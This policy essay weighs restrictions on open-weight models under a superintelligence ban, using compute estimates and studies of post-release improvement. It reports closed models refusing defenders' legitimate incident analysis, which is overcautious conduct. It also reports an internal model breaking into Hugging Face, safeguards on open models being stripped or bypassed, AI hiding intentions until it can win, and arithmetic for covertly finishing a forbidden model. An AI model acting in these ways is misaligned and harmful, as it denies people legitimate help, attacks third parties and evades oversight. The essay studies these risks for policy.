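In danielms's defence, an American rule on publication would do no more to stop Chinese releases than an American halt on training would. But the two controls are not equally weak while other countries stay out. If American companies may still publish, or fail to guard, the models they had when the halt began, developers abroad get the strongest available starting point for free. So a country that halts alone has more reason to keep its existing weights from spreading abroad than one that halts together with its rivals.

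A unilateral American halt could still slow developers elsewhere. US security agencies allege that Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, which China denies. If the agencies are right, a halt would leave those developers with no newer American models to imitate. Access to chips may matter more. Knaan Harpaz points out that the machines needed to make the most advanced chips come from a single Dutch company, and that a new factory costs over $20 billion. He estimates that China is two to three generations behind in AI chips, and argues that this gives it a reason to accept a mutual freeze, which would at least stop the gap from growing. His argument relies on a guess about what the Chinese government wants, and he complains, with some justification, that the United States has not seriously tried to find out.

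The strongest case for going first comes from Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023), which considered an American moratorium on training runs above roughly the largest of the day. He thought it would probably be good even with weak enforcement, no progress towards similar limits abroad, and nothing to slow chip production, better algorithms or post-training. That is a much weaker claim than saying the moratorium would be enough, and it was about the models of 2023. A moratorium on the same terms today would cap training runs at a far higher level and leave far more capable weights for others to publish, steal or build on.

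## The view that weights should stay open until harm is shown

People who hold the first two views want governments to act before anyone builds superintelligence. The third group would wait for evidence that publishing weights does serious harm. Few of them write about a ban on superintelligence. Most are responding to narrower worries about hackers, terrorists and China, so it isn't obvious how far their arguments apply to near-threshold models.

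### Concentrated power and dependence

The argument with the most backers is that open weights keep AI from belonging to a few companies. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) made this case in July 2026, amid reports that US officials might stop American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. More than two dozen companies joined Microsoft at the launch, including Meta, Nvidia, Palantir and Mistral, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI*. OpenAI appeared later on an expanded list on Microsoft's website, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

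The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights, but they think closed models also have dangers. Intruders can breach them, they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and if a few companies host all the advanced models, each company becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many independent teams can look for a model's faults and fix them. The signatories therefore want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

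They also appeal to sovereignty. An organisation with its own copy of a model keeps it even if the supplier changes the product or a government orders the supplier to switch it off. In June 2026, for example, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July. The Next Web called this the first export-control measure aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips. It also noted that Anthropic had objected to the order because other models offered much the same capability. The letter's signatories made a similar argument a month later. Countries that depend on American models have even more reason to worry. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, has made openness a matter of fairness between nations, calling for open source and the prevention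 of "new historical injustice in AI".

The letter does not mention superintelligence, but a long ban would strengthen its argument. Suppose a ban freezes progress just below the threshold for twenty years. The companies that host near-threshold models when it begins would have the most capable legal AI for the whole period, and no newcomer could overtake them by building something better. A rule against publishing those models would protect the incumbents further. People who fear concentrated power could reasonably call the start of such a ban the worst time to close the weights.

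The best reply is that a rule on near-threshold models would leave most of the benefits in place. The signatories themselves recommend running efficient, specialised models for most jobs and "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems." A hospital or small company could still download models for ordinary work, and would struggle to run the largest ones anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI accelerator chips for its open-weight Kimi K3. Publishing such a model therefore mostly helps organisations that are already large. Universities and mid-sized countries are exceptions, and they would lose real benefits under the rule.

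Open weights can also replace one dependence with another. Uren (2026), in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, reports that in August 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Nobody can take away the copies American companies already have, but those companies need a Chinese developer to keep publishing if they want better ones.

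Anthropic's reason for not signing was narrower than many people assumed. Three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never sought a ban on open weights, and he agreed with the signatories about competition and customer control. He rejected their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology it helps attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, whereas producing and distributing a defence takes years even if everything goes well. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the tests would have to be global to work.

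Such testing would be a precursor control if a failed test could block publication. Amodei's list of risks to test for includes alignment as well as cyber and biological dangers, but he does not propose a test for how easily others could push a model past a threshold. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he says it doesn't matter for that risk whether anyone publishes the weights.

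Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with free ones. Signing the letter also didn't commit anyone to leaving AI development alone. Willison records that four days after it appeared, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Someone who shares danielms's view could consistently sign both letters.

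### Whom withholding delays

In July 2026 the download site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Its response team asked commercial closed models to help analyse the attack, but they refused because the requests contained real attack code. The team then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later found that an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible. For a while, the defenders faced a frontier model without help from the closed models they had asked. One incident can't show how common this is, and Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused.

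Commey built a mathematical model of this worry. A laboratory has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and must decide whether to release the weights. If it withholds them, others eventually get an adequate substitute through theft, distillation, resold access, a foreign release or their own work. Sophisticated adversaries do so at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*, independently of each other. Each group's chance is the same at every moment, so the average waits are 1/*a* and 1/*d* years. Benefits and harms count for less the later they come, at a discount rate *r*.

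Someone who gets access at time *T* has e^(−*rT*)/*r* discounted years of use ahead. Averaged over all the possible waits, this comes to *a*/(*r*(*a* + *r*)) for adversaries, and the same with *d* for defenders. Withholding the model therefore gives adversaries an advantage of

(1/*r*) × [*a*/(*a* + *r*) − *d*/(*d* + *r*)]

discounted years, which is positive exactly when *a* is larger than *d*. In Commey's baseline, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, with a discount rate of 0.35. The advantage is then about 0.18 discounted years, or roughly two months.

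Release gives everyone the model at once, so it adds the most capability to whoever would otherwise have waited longest. If a well-funded criminal group would soon have had a substitute anyway, release adds little to what it can do and may add more to a small security team. But opportunistic attackers, who would never have stolen or distilled anything, wait longest of all, and release gives them almost the full capability. The access formula alone therefore can't say whether to publish. For that, Commey compares the total welfare under each policy:

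*W* = ∫ e^(−*rt*) (*b* − *h*) d*t* − *I*

Here *b* is the yearly benefit, *h* is the expected yearly harm, and *I* is a one-off expected loss, which for open release reflects the fact that nobody can recall the weights. The paper compares four policies, first at the baseline and then across 2,048 combinations of inputs:

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
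|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then open release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open release with removable safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate open release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The inputs are illustrative and do not come from data, so the shares are not probabilities. The shares also change a lot with the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access is best in 7.7 percent of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3 percent with wide ones. The exercise does show that faster adversaries alone do not justify release.

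Controlled access is still better than open release in several situations, especially when opportunistic misuse would be severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find a substitute. Among the quarter of combinations with the least misuse, it is better in 2.5 percent, and among the quarter with the most, it is better in 38.2 percent. It also looks better if defenders find substitutes quickly, because release then helps attackers more. If the irreversible loss *I* is large enough, controlled access is better no matter how fast adversaries find a substitute.

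A temporary delay can also help, provided that defenders use it. At Commey's baseline rates, a selected defender with a window of 1.7 years has about a 72 percent chance of putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With slow defenders and fast adversaries, the chance can be as low as 11 percent for a one-year window, and a longer window barely raises it.

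The one large real trial of withholding a model began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before Z.AI's GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The findings are good evidence that withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders some time, although they come from the company that withheld it. They are weaker evidence that it protected users, because a known vulnerability is still dangerous until users install the fix.

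The argument has some force when applied to a ban on superintelligence. States and large companies are best able to push a near-threshold model past the threshold, and they are also the most likely to obtain one whatever its developer does. If they would all have the model within a year, a rule against publication mostly keeps it from people who could not have taken it past the threshold anyway.

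One reply is that Commey's model covers a single laboratory's decision. Releases by foreign and rival developers contribute to the adversaries' rate *a*, and a rule that bound every developer would stop them and lower *a*. A general rule may therefore achieve a good deal even if one laboratory would achieve little by withholding its weights alone. This depends on wide participation, which is a weakness of every other version of a ban too.

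The other reply is that the result depends on *I*. At the baseline, immediate release with safeguards beats controlled access by 0.347, with *I* set at 0.38 for that kind of release. Raising *I* above about 0.73 would reverse the result. Someone who thinks that publishing a near-threshold model carries even a small chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence would choose a much higher number, and someone who thinks the chance is nil would choose a lower one. Commey states that the model assumes a value for catastrophic outcomes, so it can't settle this disagreement. The model's account of defence also applies poorly to a ban on superintelligence, because an extra copy in honest hands may help to patch software but does little to stop someone else from secretly training a forbidden system.

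### Waiting for the first harms

Scott Alexander's case for waiting is mostly political. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting to them, often excessively. Reformers who ask for restrictions in advance will therefore use up a lot of political capital and probably lose, whereas after the first small disaster they will get the restrictions with almost no effort. He concludes that they should act pre-emptively only when waiting for one would be too late.

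Alexander thinks hacking clearly isn't one of them, because criminals will do billions of dollars of damage and the government will ban open weights long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but he notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks is zero. He argues that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a poisoned letter that would have killed one person will kill two, and governments will panic. The best objection, which he raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. But he expects attacks to become more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking will get the public's attention in any case.

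Alexander makes an exception for takeover by a superintelligence. A system clever enough to defeat humanity would hide its intentions until it was sure to win, so there might not be a small disaster to react to first. Preparing could also take years of alignment research. He therefore supports acting in advance against superintelligence while staying neutral on open weights.

Near-threshold models belong to both categories. Their use as hacking tools would probably give plenty of warning, but their use as starting points for a superintelligence might give none. By Alexander's own test, that calls for acting early. He avoids this conclusion because he thinks the takeover threat from open weights is limited, but his three reasons for thinking so all get weaker under a ban.

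His first reason is that nobody knows how to align AI yet, so hobbyists can't undermine any control that the big companies have. Under a ban, though, those companies would have stopped, and whoever pushed a downloaded model past the threshold might be the only one building an unaligned superintelligence. His second reason, a familiar one, is that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and could give warning if the companies learn to align them. Under a ban, open models could catch up, and there would then be no stronger and friendlier AI to help against a forbidden one unless governments had built it themselves.

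Alexander gives the third reason in a note at the end of the essay. He recalls that he and others objected when OpenAI planned in 2016 to share its work openly, because they expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak. Anyone with a copy could then have been "their own frontier lab". He finds today's world less frightening because people who download a model can use it "but not improve upon it." If near-threshold models turn out to exist, that reassurance fails for them, and by his own reasoning they would pose the danger he feared in 2016.

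The exemption therefore undercuts the argument for waiting if holders can make that last improvement. Alexander would probably not mind much. He says that advocates may support otherwise good policies that incidentally harm open weights, as long as they admit the harm. A ban on superintelligence with precursor controls could be such a policy. He opposes making open weights the main target, but this is tactical advice that someone could follow while supporting strict rules on near-threshold models.

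His approach could also work by accident. Today's models can already hack, so the first serious harms may come well before any near-threshold model, and restrictions adopted in response could be in force by then. This requires the public to react strongly and soon enough, and to a harm that people can see open weights caused.

This view faced an early test in October 2026, when a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". Soon afterwards the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals, with hackers suspected of stealing billions. A few weeks earlier Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos openly in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he nervously stood by most of this argument, but was no longer sure that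 "fine" was the right word. He mentions that the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have had to get people to visit.

The evidence is ambiguous. Defenders disclose the flaws they find, so a rush of disclosures may mean that defence is working, and hackers were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before GLM-5.3. The political reaction is a little clearer. In late November Uren described a new congressional report on American companies' reliance on Chinese open-weight models. One of its main recommendations was that the United States develop its own open-weight models, which is nearly the opposite of the reaction Alexander predicted. However, the report was more about dependence on China than about hacking, and the harms may not have been bad enough yet to provoke the reaction he expected.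 Still, a policy of waiting for the first harms works only if people recognise them, and after Black October even close observers disagreed about whether they had seen any.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Some supporters of openness don't want to rely on later restrictions at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence today and want it to become central to AI policy.

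Kapoor and Narayanan gave the fuller argument earlier in the year in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Controls on nuclear weapons could rely on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They see no equivalent in AI, where the main techniques are common knowledge and rivals catch up with the leading models within months. They argue that controls on the spread of models would therefore delay it by a few months at most, unless governments kept adding to them, first by licensing releases and perhaps eventually by restricting where researchers may travel. If such controls were the main defence, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them all at once and leave society with no other defence prepared.

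Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than people at finding certain flaws. The tools mainly helped defenders, who had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan would give defenders the same advantage with AI by paying for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

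They admit that American governments have been poor at this kind of work and that the transition will be painful. Progress does look slow. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) concludes that critical infrastructure operators in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

Resilience probably does not carry over from misuse to superintelligence. It works for hacking because attacks are frequent and most victims recover, so defenders learn from each attack. People who want a ban on superintelligence fear a failure that nobody recovers from, which would leave no chance to learn from it and try again. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to change society slowly because organisations take years to adopt new technology, but they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for adoption. A secret project to build superintelligence wouldn't have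 to wait for it either.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject the question. AI as Normal Technology, their website, sums up one of their essays with the claim that there is "no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". If this is right, near-threshold models are not a special category and there is little reason to ban superintelligence. So the resilience argument is mostly an argument against having a ban. Someone who wants a ban can't use it to argue for leaving weights open, because it depends on denying the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

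Two parts of this argument are still useful to supporters of a ban. Better screening of DNA orders and stronger computer security would also hinder an AI that had escaped control, though perhaps not for long if it were superintelligent. The warning about brittle controls also applies fully to a ban, so a government that adopted precursor controls would be wise to fund resilience as well, in case those controls failed.

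The remaining disagreement is partly about what AI can do today, which tests can help resolve. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and have begun to measure it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked results, on which AI has improved very fast, and open-ended tasks, on which it has not. Their results are reassuring for now if getting a near-threshold model past the threshold takes original research, but much less so if it mostly takes many rounds of training against a measurable score, which AI already does well.

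## What it would take to push a near-threshold model over the line

The first two views differ over how much work remains once somebody has the weights. Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody has built a superintelligence or knows what the best legal models would still lack. The closest evidence is how far people have improved models that someone else released.

Someone with the weights could post-train the model, connect it to tools, let it work for longer on each problem, resume the original training, or have it do AI research and apply the results to itself. People have tried all of these on released models, and the results have varied widely.

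### How Llama 3.1 405B improved after its release

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, spread only after that. OpenAI previewed o1 in September, and DeepSeek published R1 the following January. Llama's weights had not changed, but people now knew how to get better performance from them.

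The startup Nous Research fine-tuned Llama both before and after this change. Its first version scored only slightly higher than Meta's own on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (44.8 percent against 42.7 percent), and lower on hard mathematics, according to the *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024). A year later Nous applied reasoning methods to the same Llama weights. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 70.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the set. Test settings may have differed between the two reports, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

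Nvidia got further and explained how in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). Its engineers cut the model from 405 billion weights to 253 billion to run it on eight H100 chips, then recovered lost performance by distilling from the original and pre-training further. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions, many written by R1, and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning in mathematics and science. The result scored 76.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 43.4 percent for Meta's version. In April 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it the most capable open model.

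A latent capability is an ability that a model's weights can support but that nobody yet knows how to bring out. It is hard to see what test in July 2024 would have revealed this one. Nvidia also published its training code and the complete post-training dataset, so the next team could start from those.

Continued pre-training contributed less than the reasoning methods. Before any reasoning training, Nvidia's smaller model had gone from 69.6 to 80.4 percent on a set of mathematics problems and handled long documents better, but it scored slightly below the original on a broad knowledge test. Nvidia used 153 billion tokens (word fragments) for this stage. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that is about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 0.6 percent of the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported for Llama.

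Someone trying to cross the threshold for the first time under a ban might not match these gains, because they would have no stronger model to copy, as Nvidia had with R1. This is only a partial obstacle, because Nvidia's model overtook R1 on science questions, and Nvidia's engineers credit reinforcement learning for that. Results also depend on the developer's skill. Cogito 405B, another developer's reasoning model built on the same Llama weights, scored 40.8 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition on which Hermes 4 scored 81.9.

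Old weights aren't always the best place to start, either. Hermes 4 is built on Llama, which Meta trained with about nine times as much computation as DeepSeek used for the original R1, yet an updated R1 beat Hermes 4 on both the competition and GPQA Diamond.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an expert could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) considers an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This also fairly describes the holder who would most worry the enforcers of a ban. The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's best internal methods. They trained one version of the model in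 biology with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles with a command line.

Removing the model's refusals was easy. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero and its general ability hardly suffered. Making it more capable was much harder:

- In biology the model improved substantially on many tests, though partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It ended up one point above OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal tests and below it on the other three. On outside tests it roughly equalled o3 and beat a version of R1 with web access by three to five points.
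- In hacking the gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. No version of the model could get through any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on successful examples and picking the best of several attempts, and neither added more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues think the hacking version improved so little because its failures came from weak general skills rather than weak hacking skills. The model misjudged how long things would take, used its tools badly and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such general skills, so a narrow course of extra training could add little.

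The study didn't test self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, although OpenAI's safety framework tracks it and it is the ability that matters most for a ban. The researchers skipped it because they thought gpt-oss was far from the level of concern and that incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to change that much. This judgement was reasonable in August 2025, but it was untested, and OpenAI had an interest in reaching it because it wanted to publish the model. The researchers do warn that they used little training data and simple agent software. They add that a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level even if no single release made much difference.

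Some of this is now out of date. Open models have become far better at hacking than gpt-oss was, as GLM-5.3 showed in 2026. Post-training also takes less human skill than it did, as Intology's Locus showed. The explanation for why the gains were so small may still hold.

Llama gained more than 30 points on science questions and gpt-oss gained little in hacking because Meta had left more room for improvement than OpenAI had. Meta finished Llama before reasoning methods were common, while OpenAI applied its best methods to gpt-oss before releasing it. If that is right, a fully trained model released today may be close to the limit of today's methods, and most of the danger comes from methods that nobody has found yet. A ban that stopped research into better training would then do a lot to keep old weights harmless. If the ban allowed that research, regulators would have to assume that another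 advance like reasoning might be found and would work on every copy in circulation.

A more useful experiment than OpenAI's would be to give independent teams a one- or two-year-old open-weight model, the latest methods and several fixed computing budgets, then measure how much better the model gets at AI research. Repeating this every year would show how quickly new methods raise the capability that old weights can reach, and how much computing that takes.

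### Tools, agent software and more inference

Agent software can improve a model's performance without further training by breaking a task into steps, giving the model tools and checking its work. *Hermes* (2024), a system for managing telecoms networks that is unrelated to the Nous models, raised Llama 3.1 405B's success rate on two tasks from 5 percent to 45 percent. That was still below the 82.5 percent that OpenAI's GPT-4o reached with the same software, although the designers had written the prompts with GPT-4o in mind.

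A more recent system, also called *HERMES* (2025), connects a language model to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so that the model can test its reasoning as it goes. Across four mathematics benchmarks and three models of different sizes, it beat ordinary prompting by an average of 23.4 percent. Taking a majority vote among several answers did no better than ordinary prompting. HERMES beat the strongest alternative, in which a second model scores the answers, by only 5.7 percent.

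More computation at inference can help a lot if the model has learned to use it. Hermes 4 scored 11.4 percent on the mathematics competition with its reasoning switched off and 81.9 percent with it on, using the same weights. Extra computation helps much less if the model hasn't learned to use it well. Wallace and colleagues found no gain from having many copies of gpt-oss vote on biology questions, and they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

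All these gains came on tasks where success can be checked with a program or an answer key. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers adopted reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more inference. It found no speed-up on one index, built from a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One explanation it offers is that recent training has not focused on that kind of task. Someone trying to build a system better than people at *all* cognitive tasks would also need gains on tasks that are hard to score.

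Relying on inference also keeps a holder dependent on hardware. If a model is superintelligent only when it runs on 10,000 chips, its owner has to keep those chips, and inspectors can look for them. Training, by contrast, happens once, and the improved weights are as easy to copy as the old ones.

### An illustrative calculation

As a hypothetical example, suppose that crossing the threshold takes 10^27 FLOP of training and that a released model has already had 90 percent of that training. Someone with the weights would have to provide the other 10^26 FLOP.

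The remaining computation would shrink as methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume that it falls by a factor of three each year, which is close to an older estimate cited in Kembery's *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024). In that estimate, Ho and colleagues found that the efficiency of language models doubled about every 8.4 months, or grew 2.7-fold a year. Their 95 percent interval was 5.3 to 13 months, or 4.8-fold to 1.9-fold a year.

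If crossing takes *N* operations, the released model supplies a share *s* of them, and needs fall by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years the holder still has to provide

*N*(1 − *s*) / *g*^*t*

If the compute required falls threefold each year for three years, 10^26 FLOP becomes about 3.7 × 10^24. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, deliver about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year at 40 percent of their peak speed, so one hidden cluster of that size would need about 18 years. A company with 1,000 H100s would need three and a half months.

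The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them:

| Assumption | FLOP left after three years | Sixteen H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.7 × 10^24 | 18 years | 3.5 months |
| Methods stop improving | 10^26 | 500 years | 8 years |
| Needs fall 1.9-fold a year | 1.5 × 10^25 | 73 years | 14 months |
| Needs fall 4.8-fold a year | 9 × 10^23 | 4.5 years | 26 days |
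| Released model supplies 50% | 1.9 × 10^25 | 93 years | 18 months |
| Released model supplies 99% | 3.7 × 10^23 | 22 months | 11 days |

If the cluster ran at half its peak speed in a low-precision number format, as the treaty's drafters assume, it would need about seven years instead of 18.

The eighteen-year figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes that the holder starts after three years and never adopts a better method. If the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, a holder who waited about 5.7 years could then finish the job in one year on sixteen H100s. A conditional ban might last for decades, which would leave time to wait. A holder with money could instead run 18 such clusters in different places, with chips costing about $9 million in all, and finish in a year if the clusters worked together perfectly. In practice it would take longer, because splitting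 a training run across distant sites wastes a lot of time on communication.

By the same arithmetic, a project starting from nothing three years later would need 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much as one with the released model. If methods improve threefold each year, they cut the compute needed by a factor of ten in 2.1 years. In this example, keeping the weights from a hidden project would therefore delay it by about two years if research continued elsewhere. If the ban also stopped research, the project without the weights would never close the gap. Rules on release are therefore most useful when combined with limits on research, a combination that the MIRI treaty lacks.

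Counting operations is a crude way to measure the remaining work, and could overestimate or underestimate it. Estimates of efficiency come mostly from models that developers trained from scratch. A holder can't easily change the architecture or early training of a finished model, so some improvements would be of no use. The model may also lack something other than computation, which no amount of further training would provide.

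But Llama's history shows that a small amount of the right training can improve a model far more than its share of the total FLOP would suggest. Nvidia's distillation and continued pre-training would have taken sixteen H100s about 14 months, not counting the reinforcement learning. If the last step to superintelligence resembled the step to reasoning, training the released model might already have used well over 99 percent of the computation needed.

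The most alarming estimate uses a figure from MIRI's later analysis, that compute needs fall by as much as 60-fold a year. Sixteen H100s would then finish in less than a day. But that rate describes how fast developers catch up with a capability that some model already has, often by learning from that model's outputs, so it is probably a poor guide to reaching a capability for the first time. It would become a better guide once a project had crossed the threshold and others could copy it.

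### Who has the chips

In the base case, the danger comes from holders of a thousand or more chips. China is the most likely home of a large project outside American control, and new estimates of what the country can run appeared in October and November 2026.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined that with figures for Huawei's estimated chip sales. They estimate that the site has about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

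A 14-fold gap in compute is a serious handicap in building the next frontier model, but it matters little for finishing one that already exists. At 40 percent of peak speed, a site with 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in about 32 hours. Without any improvement in methods, the full 10^26 would take 36 days, or 81 days at the bottom of the interval. Even training the model from scratch, at 10^27 FLOP, would take only about a year, compared with less than four weeks for Colossus 2. These times assume that every chip at Horinger works on one training run, and that Huawei's chips are as easy to use efficiently as Nvidia's. Neither is likely, since the site probably serves many customers and Huawei's software is less mature. The real times would therefore be longer, but still short enough for a determined state.

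China can also rent computing power abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, Chinese users have remote access to foreign computing power equivalent to about a million H100s this year (about 12 Horingers) and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Foreign governments have more influence over these chips than over Huawei's, because the data centres are outside China and their owners could monitor customers or cut them off. China's domestic supply is much tighter. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

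Nobody could hide the data center site at Horinger. Satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for it, and Cottier and Bye could even tell that some of the cooling fans were turning. But the images can't show what the chips are computing, so a government that wanted to finish a forbidden model there would only have to conceal the computation.

Smaller projects would be much harder to spot. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's current load at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. In proportion, a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would use about two megawatts and cost about $80 million. It would fit inside an ordinary data centre and would probably not stand out from above. Many companies, universities and governments own that many chips or could rent them. On these numbers, a large class of organisations could finish a near-threshold model, though hobbyists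 could not. These organisations mostly obey the law, which helps enforcement, but no government has ever had to inspect them in this way.

### When AI does the research

Having the model find its own improvements could invalidate all these calculations. The best evidence that AI can already do part of this comes from METR, whose researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

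METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

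The estimate is more uncertain than its interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from other developers. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the result unsurprising but concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about them.

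Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to work out what a doubling implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that better methods are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. For overall progress to double through methods alone, methods would have to improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast as before. Research on methods in turn needs both labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*. If the two matter equally, the pace of research is proportional to

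√(*L* × *C*)

If the computing power available for experiments stays the same, making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Each new idea is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra estimates that the current boost is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold.

The same formula suggests why an outsider with the same model would get much less from it. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's offhand estimate that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users have. Someone with as much labour as a leading lab but a ten-thousandth of its experimental computing would do research 100 times more slowly. If the labour is also AI, it has to run on the outsider's chips too, so labour and experimental computing both fall 10,000-fold, and so does the pace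 of research. This applies a simple model far beyond the case Cotra built it for, but it supports danielms's claim that current open models are of little use for self-improvement to anyone without a lot of hardware. A company with 1,000 chips would be better placed than an ordinary user, though still far behind a lab.

However, an outsider can use other developers' discoveries instead of making its own. Nous waited until others had shown how to build reasoning models, then applied the methods to weights it already had. Anthropic evidently thinks its own methods would be useful in the same way, since it told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

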